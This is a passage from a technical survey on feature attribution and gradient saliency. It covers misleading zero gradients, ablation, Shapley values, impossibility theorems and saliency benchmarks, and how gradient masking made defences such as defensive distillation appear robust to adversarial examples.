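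Later methods are meant to avoid the flat part. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the stretch where the logit changes quickly, and *IG2* (2024) replaces the straight line with a path that leaves flat regions sooner. These changes may reduce the noise, but an input that equals its baseline value can still score zero.

### Removing one input or several

Ablation replaces an input with another value and reruns the model, so it measures a finite effect directly. The table below compares ablation with the gradient and integrated gradients on four small functions, using 0 as both the replacement value and the baseline. The last two columns show how far the output drops.

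| Function and input | Gradient for a, b | Integrated gradients for a, b | Removing a alone, b alone | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| min(a, b) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| ab at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| a + b − 2ab at (1, 1) | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 0 |

The two inputs in the top row are redundant, so only removing both has an effect. The function in the bottom row is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Removing both inputs there has no effect, but removing either one alone changes the output. The inputs in a group can therefore have influence even when removing the whole group has no effect, so a thorough test also has to remove smaller groups.

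Arora and colleagues point out that testing every combination of n components would take 2ⁿ runs of the model. Limiting the size of the combinations reduces the number of runs, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens still has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. If the prompt states a fact in three places, ablating every pair could still miss the fact's influence, because at least one copy would remain.

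The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, combines removals of different sizes. Computing it means starting from the baseline, switching the inputs to their actual values one by one, and recording how much each switch changes the output. An input's score is its average change over all possible orders. In the top row of the table, whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 1/2. In the bottom row, the first input adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, so both average zero. There are even more orders than groups, so for most models researchers have to sample orders or take a shortcut. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, a single order for an image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 runs.

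### Replacement values outside the training data

Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2016 that images with some pixels removed often look unnatural, so the score may drop only because the network was not trained on such images. An unusual replacement value can also cause a false zero. Suppose the lender's software treats an age of 0 as a missing entry and fills in 50. Replacing a 50-year-old's age with 0 then has no effect, although replacing it with 70 might.

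For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. However, this baseline does not correspond to any real text. Madsen and colleagues advise training the model on inputs with stand-ins for missing tokens, which addresses the problem more directly, but an auditor who receives a finished model cannot do that.

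Sarpong and Commey note that using only replacements that are realistic given the other inputs keeps the inputs close to real data but requires an estimate of how the inputs depend on one another. This method also creates another kind of false zero. If an application contains both age and date of birth, the only realistic age is the applicant's actual one. The replacement always equals the original, so age scores zero even if the model uses age and ignores the date of birth. Drawing the age independently would expose its influence, but would also produce applications in which the age contradicts the date of birth.

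### The impossibility theorem

Better baselines and paths cannot remove the problem entirely. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) that integrated gradients, SHAP and similar methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input.

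The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, meaning that a model's behaviour near the input puts few constraints on its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

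The function 4x(1 − x) illustrates the argument. With 0 as the baseline, its score at x = 1 is zero, and so is the score of a function that is 0 everywhere. But near x = 1 the first function falls steeply, while the second stays constant. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell them apart, so they must answer "the model responds to x" with the same probability p for both. That answer is right for the first function and wrong for the second, so they would do equally well by ignoring the score and giving that answer at random with probability p.

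The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that a zero from such a method means the model is locally insensitive to the input. It does not show that the scores are useless for every trained network, since the functions that cause the failure may be unlike those that training produces. It also does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient at x = 1 differs between the two functions, since it is −4 for one and 0 for the other.

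Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem is about how little we can learn about the model from those two properties. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is therefore not quite accurate.

### Replies to the theorem

Günther and colleagues extend the argument to other methods, including plain gradients. They imagine a user who knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. The prediction at x rules out some of those functions, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it narrows down the predictions the model could make on a random sample of other inputs.

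By this definition, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if the size of the gradient has a known limit. The proof takes any function that fits the prediction and bends it in a tiny region around x to give it the required gradient without changing its values on the sample. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast they can change, such as the curvature bound in Taylor's theorem. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees unless their depth is limited. Adding more explanations does not help as long as their number is finite.

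Günther and colleagues define informativeness in terms of predicting the model's behaviour elsewhere, but an auditor may need much less. A single non-zero gradient for age still refutes noninterference, even if it doesn't help predict the model's output for the next applicant. A zero gradient has no such use, so their result weakens the inference from a zero gradient more than the inference from a non-zero one. They prove their results for tabular data and leave text and language models for later work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code.

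Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem does not cover their method, Matryoshka attribution. The method learns only the order of the components, which adding a constant to every score does not change, so completeness does not apply. More importantly, it directly optimises the task for which the researcher wants the scores, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. The method therefore falls outside the theorem, but its scores are still evidence only about the task and the replacement values used in training.

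*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring features individually fails even for very simple functions if they contain a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, and proves a positive result for such scores. For the two-input network, scoring a and b as a group would reveal the influence that removing them separately misses, but this requires finding the right groups.

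*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but addresses a different question. It gives a proof, checked in Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. The argument relies on several equally good models ranking the features differently. For example, two training runs might give a lender one model that relies on age and another that relies on date of birth. This disagreement matters to anyone who wants to learn which feature predicts repayment, but an auditor of one deployed model can ignore it because the scores only need to be right for that model.

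### What random replacements can establish

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the question of influence, the auditor can replace the input with random values and count how often the output changes. If a share p of all replacements would change the output, the chance of seeing no change in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

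If each replacement has a 1% chance of changing the output, the chance that 300 independent replacements all leave it unchanged is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if none of 300 replacements changes the output, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate of change is below about 1%. In general, if none of n replacements changes the output, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

This test works well on the loan model. For the 50-year-old who earns 40 and asks for 30, replacing the age with a random one between 20 and 80 changes the score whenever the new age is above 60, which happens a third of the time. The gradient at 50 is zero, but the chance that the score stays the same in all ten trials is under 2%. The test needs no access to the model's internals, and it works for functions with jumps.

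If the auditor tests three hundred ages on one applicant, the limit applies only to that applicant. To get a limit for all the lender's customers, the auditor has to draw a new customer as well as a new age for each trial. If the output is a probability, this second test also limits the average size of the change to about 0.01, and the variance due to age, as defined in the total Sobol index, to about 0.005. However, if most customers ask for small loans, a 1% limit over all customers is compatible with a large effect on the few older people who ask for large ones.

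The trials also have to be independent, and the auditor should fix their number in advance. Testing many inputs requires more trials for each input, because every test has a chance of error. For 20 inputs and an overall confidence of 95%, about 600 trials per input are enough for a limit of 1% on each. If a language model samples its words, the auditor should compare the logits or probabilities, since the text can change between runs even when the input doesn't.

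No number of random trials usefully limits how often an adversary who chooses the replacement can change the output. Suppose that only one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 changes the output. The true rate of change is 0.002%, and the chance that 300 random tokens include that one is about 0.6%. The auditor would almost certainly see no change and correctly report a rate below 1%, but an attacker who knows the token can change the output every time.

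## How gradient saliency performs when tested

Researchers rarely know what a trained network relies on, so they usually cannot check its saliency maps directly. Most tests instead scramble the network's weights or remove the inputs that a method ranks highest. Few tests examine the lowest-scoring inputs, which would include any that influence the output despite having a zero gradient.

### Scrambling the weights

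Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map can't help anyone debug a network if it looks the same when the network's weights are random. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In a second check, they trained a copy of each network on shuffled labels. The copy memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new images.

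Plain gradients changed substantially in both checks. Guided Backprop, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave mixed results. When the top layers were random, their signed scores no longer correlated with the originals, but their maps still showed the outline of a photographed bird. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight check and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to it.

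Plain gradients also do well when only the coding of the input changes. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that give the same outputs for the same digits, although one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The networks had identical gradients, but the gradient multiplied by the input differed. The same happens in the linear loan model if the lender records income as the difference from 40 and adjusts the constant to keep the outputs the same. The gradient for income is still 0.2, but for an applicant who earns 40, the gradient multiplied by the input falls from 8 to 0.

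Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the weight check favours noise. They prove that a map of random noise scores close to the best possible mark, because two independent noise maps are not similar. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of why they pass. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the image with blurred patches, Guided Backprop predicted the effect on the output better than plain gradients did.

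They also point out that correct zeros count against a method. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't respond to it whatever the upper layers do, so an accurate method gives that pixel zero both before and after the upper layers are randomized. These shared zeros make the two maps more alike, which lowers the method's score. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result depends on the task. On images with two objects, only one of which determines the label, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed.

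Adebayo and colleagues proposed the checks as a way to reject methods. Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the weights, but they object to using the checks to rank methods. The checks also can't detect false zeros. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a misleading zero gradient at x = 2, but random weights may well give a non-zero slope there, and the gradient would then pass.

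### Remove and retrain

A more direct test is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and see how far accuracy falls. But networks do badly on any image that is missing enough pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. When they trained a new network on images altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the first network's fall in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

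The remove and retrain (ROAR) benchmark ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. A better method should lower the new networks' accuracy more. On three large sets of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random did.

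That result is for signed gradients, which rank pixels with large negative gradients last. Squaring the gradients ranks pixels by gradient size, as gradient saliency normally does, and did slightly better than random. Two methods that combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of each image did far better. One averages the squared gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the scores. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class is left in the images, which may differ from what the original network used. They also acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature has been removed. They respond by testing several removal levels and comparing each with random removal. They argue that if accuracy falls further than under random removal, the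 removed pixels were probably informative to the original network too.

Later critics found that the holes affect the result. Srinivas and Fleuret noted in 2019 that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. For example, a method that removes exactly the pixels that make up a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant called ROAD, which fills the holes with noisy interpolated values so that the network can't tell where they were.

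Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR favors methods that remove pixels in large patches, and that ROAD does not fix this. Removing one random rectangle that covered half of each bird photograph cut the retrained accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of scattered pixels left it at 71%. Neither choice depends on the network, but ROAR would rate the rectangle as much better. Blurring a saliency map can't add information about the network, but it makes the removed patches larger. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. Plain gradients tend to produce speckled maps, so part of their poor performance in ROAR may be due to the shape of the removed regions. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image.

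### Highest gradients against lowest

ROAR removes only the pixels at the top of the ranking, so it can't show whether they matter more than those at the bottom. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, therefore trained two new networks for each test, one on only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients and the other on only the k% with the smallest. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. It averages zero for a random ranking.

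For standard ResNets, a common type of image network, DiffROAR was negative on two sets of photographs whenever k was below 40%, which means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative about the class than those with the largest. For smaller networks, DiffROAR was positive at every level on photographs of house numbers, but mostly no better than random on pictures of clothing.

Networks did much better after adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool them. On the house numbers, their DiffROAR was positive at every level, and when k was 10% it was roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the standard network's. Training against larger alterations widened the gap between the top and bottom pixels on all four datasets. How far a low gradient can be trusted therefore depends partly on the network's training.

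DiffROAR shares a weakness with ROAR. Pixels can be informative without the original network using them, and in that case their low gradients would be correct. Shah and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out on real photographs, because nobody knows which features the network learned. They report similar but less consistent results without retraining. Their main response was to build a dataset for which they knew which features the network learned.

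### High scores for unused inputs

Each image in that dataset, BlockMNIST, has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern unrelated to the class. The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. But the gradients of standard networks were large on both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks were large only on the digit.

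Shah and colleagues suggest that gradients highlight places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. When they always put the digit at the top, standard networks had large gradients only there. They also studied a simpler case with ten inputs. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. Standard networks had gradients of about the same size on all of the first five inputs, whichever one carried the signal.

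Whether these scores are errors depends on what they are meant to measure. Suppose the network computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, the signal is x₃ = 1, and the other inputs are 0. The gradient for x₁ is 1. This correctly measures how the network responds to changes in x₁, since changing x₁ to −1 would lower the output from 1 to 0. But it is wrong as a measure of what x₁ contributed to this output, because x₁ is 0 and contributed nothing.

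The same defence applies to many of the poor results above. Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) say in *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?* that gradients measure sensitivity by definition, but they found that gradients do not necessarily pick out the features that matter for a prediction. Apart from rounding error and the kinks in ReLUs, the gradient gives the effect of a tiny change exactly, so we don't need a benchmark to confirm it. ROAR and DiffROAR remove whole pixels and measure the information that is left. A poor result on these benchmarks is a reason not to use gradients to find informative pixels, but gradients are still accurate about tiny changes.

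### Adding the same function to every logit

Even an exact derivative can mislead if it belongs to the wrong output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that the probabilities do not change when all the logits rise equally. This holds even if the amount added is a function g(x) of the input, because the factor exp(g) cancels in the softmax:

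exp(fᵢ + g) / [sum over j of exp(fⱼ + g)] = exp(fᵢ) / [sum over j of exp(fⱼ)]

Adding the same function g of the input to the logit fᵢ of every class i doesn't change how the model classifies, but it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g. Since g can be any function, the gradient of a single logit can be anything while the model's classifications stay the same.

This can create a false zero that no amount of sampling would reveal. Suppose a lender's model has a logit of 0.2 × income for "approve" and 0.1 × amount for "refuse". An applicant who earns 40 and asks for 30 has logits of 8 and 3, so the probability of approval is about 0.993. If we subtract 0.2 × income from both logits, the "approve" logit is zero for every applicant, and so is its gradient with respect to income. But the "refuse" logit becomes 0.1 × amount − 0.2 × income, and the probability of approval is still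 about 0.993 and depends on income as before. An auditor who looked only at the "approve" logit could prove that income does not affect that logit, and wrongly conclude that income does not affect the decision.

The argument does not carry over to probabilities. The gradient of the log probability is

∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − [sum over j of pⱼ∇fⱼ]

Adding g to every logit adds ∇g to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to one, subtracts it again in the second, so the two changes cancel. The log-odds and the difference between two logits are unaffected for the same reason.

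Srinivas and Fleuret give a separate, weaker argument for losses that also works for probabilities. Adding a ripple such as −0.001 × sin(500x) changes an output by at most 0.001 but lowers its slope at x = 0 by 0.5, so a slope of 0.5 there becomes zero. Unlike the shift of the logits, the ripple changes the output slightly, and a limit on curvature would rule it out.

Neither argument shows that the logit gradients of ordinary networks are usually misleading. The standard training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g, but in practice the gradients often highlight recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits also reflect how typical an image is of its class. They advise against using logit gradients to explain classifications.

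### Results on language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested gradient and attention scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then measured how much of the prediction survived:

(score with the kept tokens − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

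Suppose a model gives "positive" a score of 0.78 for a film review, 0.72 when only the top tokens remain and 0.50 for an empty text. The kept tokens preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the prediction. The measurement was repeated with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size to test whether that is a good result. A method's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

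With deletion, gradients had a win rate below 50% in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and English task, compared with 4 for attention. For short reviews, gradients often selected the first function word. In one review that called a film gorgeous, witty and seductive, the gradient selected "a" and lost to all 50 random sets. But Llama 3.1's gradients reached 97.2% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best result in the study. On long reviews, gradients and attention did about equally well.

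The ranking of attention and gradients also depends on how the tester removes text. For Llama 3.2 on the sentence task, attention scored slightly higher than gradients under deletion, 86.4% to 83.7%. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the tokens instead, attention dropped to 42.6% and gradients stayed at 83.4%. Deletion leaves broken text that the model may handle oddly, while replacement tokens may introduce new signals, so neither result is clearly correct. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both and treating a gap between them as uncertainty.

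The pattern was no more stable in the six other languages. On Arabic, Mistral's attention scores had a win rate of 72.6% and its gradients 39.9%, but on French, another model, LFM2, had a win rate of 73.4% with gradients and 59.6% with attention scores. Across three wordings of the prompt, the win rate of GPT-2's gradients on the sentence task ranged from 14.7% to 68.6%. A good result for one combination of model, task and prompt is therefore weak evidence of a good result for another. The attention scores were averages over all layers and heads, so the comparison does not show how well individual heads would do.

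Newer gradient methods do better on some tests. GIM beat five other gradient-based methods in most of its comparisons, and Liu and colleagues report gains from changing which output they differentiate. The distance between the old and new predictions always has a zero gradient, so their Fisher Scope uses that distance's second derivatives to find the direction in the model's final internal state that changes the predicted probabilities fastest. It then scores each token by how strongly a tiny change in its embedding can move the state in that direction. This takes only one backward pass. Another version scores tokens by their effect on the model's confidence. On word prediction and translation with six models, the two versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings. Fisher Scope can still produce a false zero, because it ignores a token that moves the state only in other directions.

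### Tests of the lowest-scored inputs

The most direct evidence about low scores comes from Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*. They ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by the size of the gradient of the training loss, replaced some of them with the dataset's average pixel value, and ran the same network on the altered images without retraining it. The network classified 99.0% of the original images correctly. The table shows its accuracy after the replacement.

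| Share of pixels replaced | Random pixels | Smallest gradients | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 69.3% |
| 50% | 73.0% | 97.9% | 25.2% |
| 70% | 42.7% | 95.2% | 18.8% |
| 90% | 20.5% | 77.2% | 14.0% |

Replacing the half of the pixels with the smallest gradients barely lowered accuracy, while replacing a random half lowered it by 26 points. This is good evidence that small gradients help identify pixels that matter less. But pixels with small gradients can still matter, since replacing the 90% with the smallest gradients lowered accuracy by about 22 points. Digits are also an easy case, because much of each image is empty background.

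The replacement value matters here too. In a version with only the digits 0 and 1, Subramanian and colleagues kept two of the 784 pixels. The network classified 99.5% of the images correctly when they filled the rest with the average value, but 78.7% when they used the lowest value.

Srinivas and Fleuret ran a similar test on small colour photographs, with a result less favourable to ordinary gradients. They compared a standard network with others trained with a penalty that keeps gradients small or makes the logits better reflect how typical an image is. They then used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the images they gave to the standard network. The standard network stayed more accurate when the pixels were chosen using the other networks' gradients than when they were chosen using its own. So a network's own smallest gradients don't always best identify the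 pixels that can be removed with little effect on its accuracy.

Other tests examine the lowest-ranked inputs less directly. In an appendix, Hooker and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels, removed the rest and retrained the network, but all the methods gave similar accuracy, so this version hardly distinguishes good methods from bad. DiffROAR compares the top and bottom of the ranking, but it also uses retrained networks. ICE leaves the model unchanged and removes the lowest-scored 80% of tokens, but only all at once.

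None of these studies replaces low-scored inputs one at a time, which would be necessary to measure how often an input with a score near zero still affects the output. Removing a block of inputs can hide their individual influence, because their effects may cancel. Accuracy also misses changes that leave the predicted class the same, such as a drop in its probability from 0.99 to 0.60. And averages over thousands of images reveal little about any particular image. When Subramanian and colleagues replaced the half of the pixels with the smallest gradients, accuracy fell by 1.1 points, so the network got at least one more image in a hundred wrong, and the gradients alone don't show which ones.

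## Zero gradients mistaken for robustness to adversarial examples

Some security researchers once proposed small gradients as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Security researchers have therefore examined small gradients more closely than most people who draw saliency maps. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) shows a photograph of a car that a network classifies as a cat after a few such alterations.

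A classifier is robust at an input if altering the input by up to a chosen amount never changes the class it assigns. Many robustness tests search for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input. This loss is minus the log of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. If the gradient is zero, the test has no direction to follow and finds no adversarial examples, though some may exist. Gradient masking is the case where they do exist but the gradient does not lead to them.

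### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that large gradients make adversarial examples easy to find, because small changes to the input then cause large changes in the output. They therefore tried to shrink the gradients, and took small gradients as a sign that an attacker would have to change the input more. But in the same paper they warn that limiting sensitivity to infinitesimal changes does not solve the problem, because it constrains a network only very near its training examples.

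Their method, defensive distillation, uses a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T before exponentiating. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. They trained one network at a high temperature, then trained a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels. They then ran the second network at temperature 1.

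Distillation made the gradients much smaller. Out of 10,000 small colour photographs, 8 had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ on the ordinary network, compared with 7,908 on a network distilled at temperature 100. The robustness test was an attack that used a saliency map to choose up to 112 pixels to change. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, the attack succeeded in 95.89% of attempts before distillation and 0.45% after.

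Suppose a network has two classes and is trained at temperature 40. It learns to give the correct class's logit a lead of 5 after division by the temperature, which leaves the other class a probability of about 0.0067. The undivided logits must then differ by 200. At temperature 1, the other class's probability is therefore e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the logits is minus this probability, and every pixel's gradient contains that slope as a factor, so the whole input gradient is zero.

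Dividing all the logits by 40 never changes which one is largest, so the network gives every image the same class at temperature 1 as at temperature 40, where the gradient is large enough to use. Lowering the temperature therefore removes no adversarial examples, and any real gain in robustness would have to come from the training.

Defensive distillation added little or no robustness. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits in a digit-recognition network added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with distillation at temperature 100. After they corrected for this scale and made two smaller changes to the attack, it succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images for an ordinary network. A month later, *Towards Evaluating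 the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported success rates of 100% on both kinds of network.

Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method. This added little evidence of robustness, because that method relies on gradients too. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that the original defence "can now be evaded" and proposes a variant.

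*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) tested ordinary and distilled networks with an attack that uses no gradients, only the class a network assigns. The fast gradient sign method had found errors in the ordinary networks but failed on the distilled ones, while the class-only attack found errors in both. For digits, its median squared change per pixel was 0.0036 for the ordinary network and 0.0042 for the distilled one. For small colour photographs, it was 0.0000056 and 0.000013. The square roots of these figures show that the distilled networks needed changes about 8% larger for digits and 52% larger for photographs. Distillation may have helped a little on the photographs, but far less than the failure of the gradient attack suggested.

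### Signs that a gradient is masked

Defensive distillation was one of several defences that masked gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and a model trained with the stronger form still classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly under their attacks.

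Masked gradients can be zero, but they can also be random, if the defence adds noise, or so large that following them is useless. Evaluators therefore look for results that would be impossible if the gradient-based test were working well. Someone who can compute gradients is free to ignore them, so the best test with gradients should do at least as well as a test without them, random sampling, or adversarial examples made for a different network. A test that takes many small steps should find at least as many errors as one that takes a single step. Allowing larger changes should never reduce the number of errors, and a test that can change the image without limit should always succeed, since it can turn the image into a picture of something else.

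*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) collects these checks and recommends comparing tests image by image, since averages can hide cases where only the gradient-free test succeeds. It also warns that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on its list. For example, a model that adds randomness to its calculations can make gradient-free tests fail too. Gradient-free tests are also slow. On one ImageNet network, the class-only test of Brendel and colleagues needed about 1.2 million runs of the model per image, while a strong gradient-based test needed about 16,000 runs and as many gradient calculations.

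Plotting the loss around an input takes less time. Gomes (2022) plotted it along the gradient direction in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. The loss rises quickly and stays high in an undefended network, and rises much less in a robust one. In several networks with masked gradients, it rises sharply close to the image and then falls again, so a single large step lands where the loss is low. One such network correctly classified 71% of unaltered images, 88.5% of images altered by a one-step test, and none of the images altered by a many-step test. Gomes expects such networks to have unusually large gradients, whereas distillation produces unusually small ones, so the size of a gradient cannot show whether it is masked.

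### Cases since distillation

Several of these signs appeared in a 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of a network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the defence's loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Fixing the random noise made the surface much smoother, which suggested that the noise was a main cause of the spikes.

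They also ran the original test on a network whose final layer they had replaced and retrained so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. The test found one for only 60% of the inputs. With better tests, the defence's accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on one set of small photographs and from 48% to 14% on another. The first version of their own report had a bug that allowed changes ten times too large, so tests that find errors also need checking.

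The alterations that fooled this defence often looked like the class they imitated. This had encouraged people to trust the defence, because robust networks often have interpretable gradients. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network can have interpretable gradients without being robust. Interpretable gradients, like small ones, are therefore not proof of robustness.

Training methods that aren't meant to defend against adversarial examples can also mask gradients. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied networks whose training clips gradients and adds noise to protect the privacy of the training data. With some settings, a gradient-based test stopped improving before it reached 100% success, which made the networks look robust. In three networks chosen to show the effect, most internal gradients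 were zero and the rest were extremely large. A gradient-free test succeeded on 95% to 99.8% of images for these networks, compared with 83% for the same design trained normally.

Even standard training can produce zero gradients. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained common types of network to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that the networks become extremely confident. For one image, a ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the less likely class should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the software returned zero, and the gradient of the loss was zero too.

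Mahmood and colleagues ran the same test twice, once with the gradient of the loss and once with the gradient of the difference between the logits. The table shows the accuracy of two versions of ResNet-20, one trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles and the other also trained on ambiguous marks. The columns give the largest change allowed to each pixel, on a scale of 255.

| Training images and gradient | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 255 |
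|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks, loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks, logits | 100% | 100% | 92.1% | 50% | 0% |
| Ambiguous marks too, loss | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Ambiguous marks too, logits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top row cannot reflect real robustness, because a change of 255 can turn a blank bubble into a filled one. In the third row, accuracy rises as the allowed change grows, which is another of the warning signs. For the network trained on clear marks, however, the logit test also found no errors for changes of up to 8, so the first test may be right for small changes even though it is badly wrong for large ones.

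Small error rates can change the result of an election. Mahmood and colleagues describe a race with a 2% margin in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. If the counting machine misread a tenth of the tampered bubbles, the trailing candidate could win by half a percentage point. The researchers did not test any real counting machine, and printing and scanning weakened many of the alterations.

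Evaluators now often check for masking, with varying thoroughness. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies defences that compress an image before classifying it, reports that replacing one defence's gradient with random noise barely changed the test's success, so the gradient had contained little useful information. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that its defence has gradients of ordinary size that match the measured change in the loss over steps of 0.01 or less. This shows that the gradients are neither zero nor miscalculated, but it reveals little about larger steps. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient matches the slope measured over small steps because both are zero, yet the function's value changes once x falls below 1.

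*Fluently Lying* (2026) reports that alterations based on an object detector's own gradients had a strong effect on it, while alterations made for other models had almost none. This is the reverse of the usual warning sign of gradient masking, so it is evidence against masking, though the evaluation did not include gradient-free tests that query the detector repeatedly.

The problem also affects models that round their numbers heavily so that they can run on small devices. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that the zero derivative of rounding creates a "false sense of security", since adversarial examples made for the unrounded version of a model often work on the rounded version too. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds no single procedure for detecting masked gradients across deterministic models, randomized models, models that combine text with images, and AI agents.

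### How far the comparison with saliency goes

Defensive distillation rests on the same mistake that people make with saliency maps, which is to assume that if tiny changes to the input have no effect, larger ones won't either. In the example with a logit gap of 200, a saliency map of the probabilities would be blank, although the network still uses the pixels to recognise the image.

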